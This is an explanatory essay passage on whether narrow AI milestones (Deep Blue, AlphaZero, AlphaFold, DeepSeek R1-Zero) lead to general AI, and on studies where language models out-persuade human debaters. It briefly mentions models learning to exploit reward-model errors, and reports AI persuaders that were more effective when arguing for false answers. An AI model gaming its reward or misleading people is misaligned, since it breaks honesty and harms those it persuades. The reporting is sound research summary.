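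Mitchell takes the term "first-step fallacy" from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who discussed it in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) and credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with the idea. The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been moving along a continuous path to general intelligence since its first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress towards the goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

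The reasoning that Dreyfus and Mitchell criticise can be set out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine has succeeded at a task that people need intelligence to do.
2. Narrow tasks and general intelligence lie on one continuous path, so success at any such task moves the field along it.
3. Therefore the machine's success is progress towards general AI.

The argument is valid. The problem is its second premise, which people rarely state and hardly ever defend. Deep Blue is a good counterexample. IBM could have doubled the number of chess chips every year and ended up with a machine unbeatable at chess but still unable to answer a quiz question. Watson is another, because its success didn't extend even to a closely related kind of question answering.

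The premise is tempting because it works quite well for people. Someone who learns to play grandmaster chess has shown memory, concentration and patience that would help in other work, and a student who can answer hard questions about a medical textbook has usually understood it. Describing programs in human terms makes the premise more tempting. The workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises a talk in which Mitchell gave the example of a program that extracts information from texts. It's natural to call this "reading" and then assume the program does roughly what a human reader does. An IBM executive made this mistake easier when he announced that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds.

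Rejecting the second premise shows only that a narrow success doesn't by itself establish progress. Dreyfus went further and argued that there was no reason to believe researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible. That claim needs a separate argument, because a path to AI may exist even if nobody has proved that it does.

The monkey comparison also assumes that we already know which approach works. In 1926 Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, and it rose about 12 metres, which is lower than a monkey can climb in a tall tree. Yet Goddard's rocket was an ancestor of the ones that reached the moon, because they also burned liquid fuel, while no amount of practice at climbing would have helped. An observer who compared only the heights would have thought climbing was the more promising method. To tell the two apart, the observer had to look at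 how each method worked and ask what would stop it from going further.

By that standard, the "first step" claims about Deep Blue and Watson were wrong, since each system relied on parts that people had built for one task. The claim about OpenAI's language models has held up much better. The models behind ChatGPT descend directly from them, and developers extended what they could do mainly by training larger networks on more text, without building a new component for each task. Mitchell treated all three claims as the same mistake. In 2021 she also called it an open question whether more layers and more data would be enough for a machine to understand what it processes, a more cautious position than Dreyfus's.

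### AlphaZero and self-play

The best reply to Dreyfus and Mitchell is that some methods from narrow AI did carry over to more general systems. AlphaZero is the usual example.

AlphaZero grew out of AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. According to Plaat, experts had thought a machine that strong was at least ten years away. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to chess and shogi.

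Reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and reward. AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is **p**, a list of probabilities for the possible moves, and the other is *v*, an estimate of the result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win. Training starts with random numbers in the network, so at first both outputs are worthless. It then repeats three steps:

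1. For each move, the program runs a search that plays out many possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that it hasn't yet explored much. The number of visits to each move gives a new and usually better list of probabilities, **π**.
2. The program picks moves for both sides from **π** until the game ends with a result, *z*.
3. The training software adjusts the network's numbers, *θ*, to reduce the error

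*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third discourages very large weights, which helps the network handle new positions. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so training the network to copy the search improves it, and the improved network then guides the next search better.

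AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, but that training used more than 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Against Elmo, a champion shogi program, it won 90 games out of 100 and lost 8. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its neural network directed the search to the most promising moves.

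Silver and colleagues were right in one respect to call the algorithm "general". They used almost the same settings for all three games and gave the program no knowledge of strategy. Moving Deep Blue to shogi would have required a programmer to write a new evaluation function, whereas AlphaZero needed only the rules and a few hours of computing.

But the researchers trained a separate network for each game, starting from random numbers, so the network that mastered shogi had no training in Go. AlphaZero was therefore a fairly general method for producing narrow systems. It also required exact rules that a computer could simulate, a clear result for every game, and the freedom to play millions of practice games. Few human activities meet all three requirements. A company can't run its annual salary negotiations a million times to find the best opening offer, and Slonim and colleagues pointed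 out that people often disagree about who won a debate.

### From board games to language models

Mathematics and programming meet some of these requirements. A computer can check the answer to a sum against the correct one, or run code to see whether it passes a set of tests. Developers can therefore reward a language model for correct answers, much as AlphaZero's training rewarded wins.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of this kind of training for its R1 models. For the experimental version, R1-Zero, the developers took a language model that had learned to predict ordinary text and gave it problems with answers that a program could check. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, including its working. A simple program rewarded correct final answers and the required layout, and nobody graded the reasoning. The training software then compared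 each solution with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes 16 solutions and 4 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software makes the word choices in the correct solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, there is no difference to learn from, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

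On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during a stage of training that used no worked examples. This training shares part of AlphaZero's method. The system produces its own attempts, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely, so the system isn't limited to copying what people have done.

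R1-Zero lacks much of the rest of AlphaZero's method. DeepSeek's researchers tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero but couldn't get it to drive the training. A chess position typically offers a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses among more than 100,000 word fragments at every step. The researchers also found it hard to train a network to judge whether a half-finished solution was going well, as *v* does in AlphaZero. R1-Zero had no opponent either. A chess program that plays itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, but people had to supply R1-Zero's problems.

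AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems, kept more of AlphaZero's design than AlphaFold did. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. This gives the search definite moves to explore and a reliable test of success, much as in a game. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

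| | AlphaZero | AlphaProof | DeepSeek's R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random network | Network trained on mathematics and code | Network trained on a vast range of text |
| Source of problems | Games against itself | Mathematical statements in Lean | Problems with checkable answers |
| Source of reward | Result of the game | Proof checker | Answer checks and code tests |
| Tree search in training | Yes | Yes | No |
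| Range | One game per network | Formal mathematics | Broad, but reward training only where a program can check the answer |

The broadest system in the table uses the least of AlphaZero's method. R1-Zero's range came from the text it learned to predict before reinforcement learning, which then made it much better at certain kinds of problem. For tasks whose answers no program can check, such as writing a tactful letter, DeepSeek trained the final R1 model partly with another neural network that estimated which answers people would prefer. That network is less reliable than the rules of chess, because the model being trained can learn to exploit its mistakes.

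AlphaZero was also not the direct source of the training method, though the two are related. DeepSeek's formula is a variant of an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari video games. Games therefore contributed to the technology of language models, partly by giving researchers an inexpensive way to test reinforcement learning.

DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), wrote in *From games to biology and beyond*, on the tenth anniversary of the Lee Sedol match, that AlphaGo still informs the company's work on the path to AGI. According to a summary of the essay on the news aggregator daily.dev, his approach is to combine Google's Gemini language models with AlphaGo's search and planning and a set of specialised tools. Hassabis has an obvious interest in presenting his company's history as a single path to general AI. The evidence supports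 him on reinforcement learning but is weaker on search, which has worked best where a computer can check each step, as with proofs in Lean.

AlphaGo probably did more for general AI by attracting people and money. Plaat recalls that after its victories, audiences everywhere invited AI researchers to explain them, entrepreneurs founded many start-ups, and established technology companies began exploring how they could use AI. He gives no figures, and some of this would have happened anyway, since neural networks were already improving quickly at recognising speech and images. Still, the effect is plausible, and it didn't depend on whether anyone could reuse AlphaGo's code.

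### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

AlphaFold shows that a system can have a large effect without being general. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists need to know the shape to understand what the protein does. Finding it in a laboratory is slow because researchers have to purify the protein, often get it to form crystals, and then work out the positions of its atoms with X-rays or another technique.

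AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* explains that the system lines up similar sequences from different organisms and analyses their similarities and differences, which contain clues about shape. If a change at position 20 in the chain often comes with a change at position 85, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because they have had to stay compatible as the protein evolved. A neural network trained on thousands of known structures turns such clues into a three-dimensional model. The second version, released in 2021, was almost 90% accurate, while earlier systems had reached 60% at most.

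When that version appeared, scientists had determined fewer than 200,000 protein structures by experiment in half a century. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions for free. According to the summary of Hassabis's essay, 3 million researchers use it, and Exame's *Google DeepMind desfaz equipe premiada com Nobel para reforçar aposta em IA* (2026) reports that they work in 190 countries. In 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

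These figures measure use and recognition better than they measure discoveries. AlphaFold's structures are predictions, not experimental results, and the claim that their accuracy is regularly "competitive with experiment" comes from the organisations that run the database. Medicines take longer still. Exame reports that Isomorphic Labs, which was set up to turn AlphaFold into drugs, received permission in January 2026 to test its first compound in people, an early stage after which many compounds fail. But AlphaFold has greatly changed how biologists work, because they can now look up a likely structure in a minute, where once they faced months of laboratory work before seeing one.

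None of this made AlphaFold more general. The 2021 version couldn't predict how several proteins fit together into complexes, although most proteins work in such groups. Extending it to do so took new versions, faster ways to search for related sequences and new checks on the results. The Scientist reports that a collaboration including DeepMind, Nvidia and EMBL-EBI has now added almost two million high-confidence predictions of complexes to the database. This progress is impressive, but it all falls within one family of problems.

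AlphaFold inherited little from AlphaZero beyond the general use of neural networks. It learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already determined, not from self-play, as AlphaZero did. Some of its most important components came from research on language, where engineers had developed networks that learn which parts of a long sequence are relevant to one another. This more general technology improved a narrow system, as did the language model that IBM eventually added to Project Debater.

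In July 2026 Exame, citing a Financial Times investigation, reported that DeepMind had broken up the original AlphaFold team. Over the previous year most of the authors had moved to other work in the company, much of it based on Gemini, and nearly a quarter of the full-time employees among them had left. Pushmeet Kohli, who founded DeepMind's AI for science group, said that the company used to organise scientists around a single problem and now builds Gemini systems that can help with many. Jumper had worked on Google's AI programming tools before leaving to join Anthropic, a rival developer of language models.

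Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that scientists aren't alarmed by the break-up, though it could look like a retreat from a successful project. AlphaFold had largely done the job it was built for, and researchers outside the company were already taking the work further. Its clearest contribution to more general AI may turn out to be the staff freed by the break-up.

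## Language models against expert debaters

IBM took about seven years to build Project Debater. By 2025 anyone could get a debate speech from a general-purpose language model with a short prompt. In 2026 researchers reported that such models had changed more minds than champion debaters in typed conversations. Developers had trained the models on text of every kind and given them no debating module.

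### How a general model debates

A language model writes its reply by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. In a debate, each prediction takes in everything written so far, including the instructions, the motion, the opponent's speech and the unfinished reply. If *c* is the instructions, the motion and the opponent's words, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the first fragments of the reply, then

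P(reply) = P(*w*₁ given *c*) × P(*w*₂ given *c* and *w*₁) × P(*w*₃ given *c*, *w*₁ and *w*₂) × …

The opponent's words are part of *c*, so they affect the probability of every fragment in the reply. If the opponent calls preschool subsidies a giveaway to the middle class, a sentence about which families would gain becomes more probable, even if nobody prepared for the remark.

Language models tend to give sensible replies higher probabilities because their training text is full of argument, from editorials and court judgments to student essays and quarrels on internet forums. A network can't predict the second half of an editorial well unless its numbers represent which side the writer is on. To predict the answer to a forum post, they also have to represent what the post claimed and what people usually say against it. Further training rewards replies that people find clear and relevant,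 which also helps in a debate. Skill at persuasion seems to be largely a by-product of this training. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, a study of short written messages, notes that the commercial models it tested had probably not been trained specifically to persuade people.

Project Debater quoted sentences from real newspaper articles, whereas a language model without a search tool generates factual claims from patterns in its network, and some of them are false.

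In 2021, Slonim and colleagues doubted that a single network could do this and said debate lay in "a territory where humans still prevail". The experiments of 2025 and 2026 tested both claims, mostly in written debates.

### GPT-4 against members of the public

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran 600 typed debates with 900 people in the United States. Their software paired each person at random with another participant or with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It also chose the topic, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and assigned the sides. The debaters had four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. They rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers counted any movement towards the opponent's side as persuasion.

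In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 did best with this information. Compared with debates between two people, it raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. Odds of 1.812 to 1 are the same as a probability of

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

which gives the paper's headline figure: GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. Without the data, it raised the odds by 21.9%, but the uncertainty ran from a fall of 16% to a rise of 77%, so GPT-4 may have been no better than a person.

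Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew the paper's conclusion that the personal data had made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, after finding a calculation error. If the data had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap this large about 7% of the time, not 4% as they had first calculated, and researchers conventionally require less than 5%. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data beat people, but it doesn't establish that the data was the reason.

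The human opponents were also fairly easy to beat. They were paid online participants, writing under a time limit for a side they might not believe in. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to finish the debate more convinced of the side they had been told to argue, so on average the human opponents failed to persuade them and may have pushed them further away.

GPT-4 did this well while using fewer words than its opponents. The researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences per stage. In a later experiment, by contrast, AI's advantage over champions depended on writing far more than they did.

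### Against experienced debaters

Three members of the Project Debater team, including Slonim, later helped test a newer model on part of IBM's original evaluation. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write two 600-word opening speeches for each of 76 of the original motions. Five language models then judged these speeches and the human experts' speeches, using the question IBM had asked people, whether each was a good opening speech for the topic. All five gave GPT-4.1 a higher average score than the human experts.

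No people rated the new speeches, which is a serious gap. The researchers had chosen AI judges that ranked the older speeches much as people had, but strong AI judges also exaggerated differences in quality. One gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5 out of 5, almost two points less than people had. The format also favoured GPT-4.1, because AI judges are known to reward tidy style. Its speeches came in neat paragraphs, with an opening, three arguments and a summary, while the human speeches were transcripts of people talking. GPT-4.1's speeches may well have been better than the experts', but this experiment can't show that they were.

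Human raters were more cautious about full debates. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) set Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 written debates of six turns each. Five people rated every debate without knowing who had written which side. The model had a win rate of 51.2%, and its average performance score placed it sixth among the 21 debaters.

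If the win rate counts each rater's verdict separately, 51.2% is 256 out of 500, which is six more than half and effectively a draw. The ranking is also less precise than it sounds, because each human averaged only five debates and a couple of awkward motions could have moved someone several places. But GPT-2 could not have come close to a draw against experienced debaters, and Llama 3.1 was no longer among the strongest models when the study appeared.

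The model generally scored higher than the humans for presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. On most measures of substance, such as evidence, originality and how convincing the arguments were, it scored about the same, which is still a high standard because the humans were practised debaters.

### Champions in a chat window

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, supported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations. Software matched each person at random with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Nobody was told which kind of partner they had.

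In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy. The listener answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers averaged the answers to measure opinion. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and were told to persuade by providing information.

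The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public, through winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, to world-championship debaters. The debaters could choose their issues and research them beforehand, and each had about five practice conversations. They also competed for bonuses of £1,000, so they were very likely trying hard.

The AI was still more persuasive than the elite debaters. It moved listeners about 14 points more than the control conversation did, and in the first experiment it beat the debaters by 6 points, so they achieved a little more than half of its effect. The AI's lead was consistent, and among the 318 human persuaders in the first two experiments, the researchers found nobody who was more persuasive than the AI.

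In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or sympathetic questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and they were 6 points less persuasive than the conversations with AI.

In the second experiment, 43 debaters received coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. Even after this coaching, AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

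### AI at human speed

The debaters faced an AI opponent that answered in under a second with almost 300 words. To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a restricted AI that had to write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about as long as a debater before sending them.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
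|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, using the formula

*ℓ* = (*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

where *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already completed. Suppose they wanted 51 words and a model had averaged 57 over the first half of its conversations. The next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 57) ÷ 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51 if the model complied. This matched the AI to the debaters on average, though not message by message.

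With these limits, AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. Because the software assigned the limits at random, the result is good evidence that AI's lead came from how much it wrote and how quickly. Word for word, its arguments seem to have been about as persuasive as those of well-coached champions.

The researchers suggest that the extra length worked mainly by making room for more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and people was too small to distinguish from zero.

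This part of the explanation is less certain than the speed test, because nobody varied the number of claims on its own. Longer messages contain more claims, but they also look more thorough and give the reader less chance to argue back. However, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. Listeners' ratings also fit this explanation. Restricting the AI lowered its scores for strong arguments and for teaching people something by about 12 points each, but lowered those for being enjoyable and understanding by only about 6 or 7.

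More claims would probably bring diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, came with a gain of 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 2.6 points would require 74 claims in a 15-minute conversation, and few people would read them all.

So the advantage came mostly from giving more information rather than arguing better. It depends on the setting, but it is real in a chat window, where a person can't type 300 good words in a second. Volume can't explain why GPT-4 with personal data beat members of the public in debates with only one or two sentences per stage, though those opponents were much weaker than champions.

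### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

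Compared with the control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. The difference of 14.7 pence is well established, with a margin of error of about 3.4 pence. The ratio is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

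AI persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, but the larger difference was in how much donors gave. Participants also rated AI higher on every persuasive technique the researchers asked about, including helping them plan a donation and appealing to their emotions. But they may simply have given high ratings to whoever convinced them.

The experiment shows that AI can change more than answers on a questionnaire, but it doesn't show that AI would be three times as good at ordinary fundraising. Donors to AppcoUK's earlier campaign gave an average of about £36 of their own money, a much harder decision than giving away part of a £1 bonus received minutes earlier. The canvassers also had to type everything, whereas they could presumably rely on their voices and faces in their normal work.

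### Persuasion and truth

Debaters and language models can both win with false arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims made in the conversations in their study and found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

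Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion using quiz questions with right and wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to persuade each quiz taker to choose a particular answer, which was correct about half the time. When the persuader argued for the correct answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time with Claude and 85.1% with a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human.

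Claude's lead was therefore about three times as large when it was misleading people. Part of the reason may be that most people would choose the correct answers with any help at all, which left little room for improvement. Even so, an ability that works better for false answers than for true ones is not a sign of better judgement. It also doesn't settle whether the model understands its own arguments, because a false answer can persuade people just by sounding right.

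### A live debate would be a different test

Nobody in these experiments repeated the San Francisco debate, with a champion, a stage and an audience. A spoken debate would remove the AI's main advantage in the chat window, which was producing five times as many words. Both sides would have the same four minutes, and neither could say that much more than the other and still be understood. The restricted AI's draw is therefore the best available guide to how a rematch would go.

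Face to face, Natarajan might gain something from his voice, his timing and his ability to read a room. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that rapport may matter more in person, though they cite recent studies in which video was little more persuasive than text. A machine with a good synthetic voice might also gain from speaking. The result of a spoken debate is therefore hard to predict from the typed conversations.

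Their study has other limits. The listeners were volunteers from an online survey site, and everyone was talking to a stranger, so neither the debaters nor the AI had the kind of trust that a friend or family doctor has. The software also stopped people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. This prevented cheating with AI, but it slowed down human persuaders who might normally have answers prepared.

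### Persuasion as a disruptive effect

Persuasion could disrupt politics and business without further progress towards general AI. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The chat experiments are consistent with his forecast of superhuman persuasion, at least for typed conversations with strangers.

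Hackenburg and colleagues worry most about the concentration of power. Large companies, political campaigns and governments already spend heavily on influencing people, and they could replace paid persuaders with a system that is more effective and available in any quantity. Even if everybody had access to the same systems, the companies that build them would have a new kind of influence, because they could decide which positions a model will argue for. For example, they might give more help to a campaign against stricter AI regulation than to one in favour of it.

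Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich one, and conversations full of factual claims could leave people better informed if the claims are true. Since listeners are poor at spotting false claims, the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy it. Accuracy varied widely between the models in the study, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders, so better accuracy is possible.

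There are good reasons to doubt that the effects will be as dramatic outside the laboratory, the most important being that they faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of earlier conversation detectably affected their donations.

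An effect of 1.9 points from a 14-minute conversation could still matter in a close election if enough people had one. But the participants were paid, and most voters won't spend that long typing to a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people see a message often matters more than how persuasive it is. An advertisement seen by ten million people may change more votes than a much more persuasive conversation with ten thousand.

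Repeated conversations might strengthen the effect by renewing an opinion before it faded, or they might weaken it. In the quiz experiment, Claude became less persuasive as the questions went on, while the human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that people became more careful after catching Claude giving bad advice. The study of short political messages found diminishing returns from larger models, so size alone may not make AI much more persuasive. But its messages were only about 200 words long, and size might matter more in a full conversation.

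The most likely early disruption is therefore to jobs in persuasion. A fundraising firm already has a list of people to contact, and it doesn't need the effects to last for months if the donor pays today. The charity experiment gives a company that raises money by text message a strong reason to try AI, even though the same system might do little to change how the country votes.

### DeepDebater

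In November 2025 Roush and colleagues presented DeepDebater, which returns to IBM's idea of dividing a debate into small jobs but gives all the debating jobs to a general language model. It takes part in American policy debate, a school and college competition in which an affirmative team proposes a specific plan and a negative team argues against it. The teams build their cases from "cards", long quotations from published sources, each with a short summary of what it is supposed to show. A round has eight speeches, with cross-examination in between.

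DeepDebater stores more than three million cards from real tournaments. For each part of a case, a group of AI agents, which are copies of a model with different instructions, works through the same loop. One writes search terms, another drafts an argument from the cards the search finds, and a reviewer accepts the draft or sends it back. Different groups handle the harm the plan would prevent, why nobody is already preventing it, and the evidence that the plan would work. DeepDebater uses the whole debate so far as input for each later speech.

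The agents all use GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model. IBM's engineers had to build and train a separate component for each job, but DeepDebater's developers could create each agent mostly by writing instructions. This makes the system easier to adapt, although its store of cards and fixed order of speeches are still specific to policy debate.

The evaluation is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Five experienced debate coaches rated three arguments by DeepDebater and three by people on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave DeepDebater's arguments 4.32 for quality and the human arguments 3.65. The researchers repeated the exercise three times, but three arguments from each are too few to represent DeepDebater or human debaters.

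DeepDebater also played 20 simulated rounds against an opening case that people had written in advance. Google's Gemini model judged the rounds and gave DeepDebater 17 wins. No human team answered its arguments during the rounds, so the experiment tested how well the system could attack or withstand a fixed case. Beating a live opponent who changes tactics is considerably harder.

Changing the judge didn't solve the problem. Claude gave DeepDebater 16 of the 20 rounds, or 80%. The paper reports 83% with GPT-4.1 as judge, which is impossible in 20 rounds unless the judge split or repeated some decisions, because 17 wins would be 85%. In any case, Sternlicht and colleagues had already found that AI judges can exaggerate differences in quality. DeepDebater may be a strong debater, but these results don't establish that, let alone that it is "superpersuasive".

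### The verdict on IBM's claims

Slonim and colleagues were wrong to doubt that a single model could debate. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 replied to the topic and the opponent's words without separate components for finding or rebutting arguments, and Llama tied with experienced debaters. DeepDebater shows that dividing up the work can still be convenient in a long and highly structured format, but its modules are copies of a single general model. Its developers didn't test whether dividing the work produced better debates than asking the same model for each speech.

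Slonim and colleagues' claim that debate lies outside AI's "comfort zone" partly stands. People no longer prevail in written persuasion, and the progress didn't require an approach unknown in 2021. It came largely from training much bigger networks of the same general kind as GPT-2, which IBM had used as a comparison, and then training them to follow instructions. But Slonim and colleagues were right that debate has no agreed way to decide who wins. Chess has fixed rules for this, whereas researchers have since judged success in debate by changes of opinion, raters' verdicts, AI judges' verdicts and donations, which don't measure the same thing.

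The language models that beat the debaters came from the line of research that had produced GPT-2, not from Project Debater. None of these experiments relied on IBM's argument-mining system or its prepared themes. Roush and colleagues call Project Debater their most prominent predecessor, but they built DeepDebater with a different model, evidence collection and software. IBM's most useful contribution to this later work was probably its collection of speeches and human ratings, which Sternlicht and colleagues used to test AI judges.

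The newer results are better evidence that general AI is near than the 2019 debate was, because these models learned debating along with many other skills. The win over the champions adds less than it seems to, because the speed test showed that it came from writing quickly and at length. The stronger evidence is that a model with no debating module could argue as well as the champions at the champions' pace.

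## GPT-6 Astra and the claims that general AI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, then announced that "AGI has arrived". Both men have a commercial interest in the claim. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither defined AGI or named a test that Astra had passed.

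Whether Astra counts as AGI depends largely on the definition. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language", and in 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that that year's language models already qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. By that definition Astra is AGI, but so were several earlier models.

OpenAI itself defines AGI much more strictly, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks, which left open whether the model met that definition.

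### Levels, profiles and learning

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by breadth and performance. Breadth is either narrow or general. Performance rises from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman" (better than everyone). The paper classes Deep Blue as a narrow virtuoso, AlphaZero and AlphaFold as narrow and superhuman, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging.

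The grid gives each general system one overall level, which is awkward if the system is brilliant at algebra and can't remember yesterday's conversation.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. It adapts human tests for ten broad abilities and scores each one separately out of 10. Only a total of 100 counts as AGI.

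| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

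The total score more than doubled, but the gains were uneven. Reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning account for 17 of the 30 extra points, and sight and hearing for another 10. The score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. A typical test of this ability is to summarise the ending of a draft novel that the user showed the model the day before. A person who could not do that would struggle to keep almost any job, even if they were good at mathematics.

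Adding up the scores can hide such a gap. A model with full marks in every other area but a zero for long-term memory would score 90 and seem nearly complete. Multiplying the ten scores instead would be no more helpful, because GPT-5's single zero would reduce its overall score to zero. The ten separate scores are the most useful part of *A Definition of AGI*.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, makes the related criticism that researchers have to choose how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the results and what kinds of memory to allow. The list of abilities itself comes from an established theory that AI developers can't revise to suit themselves.

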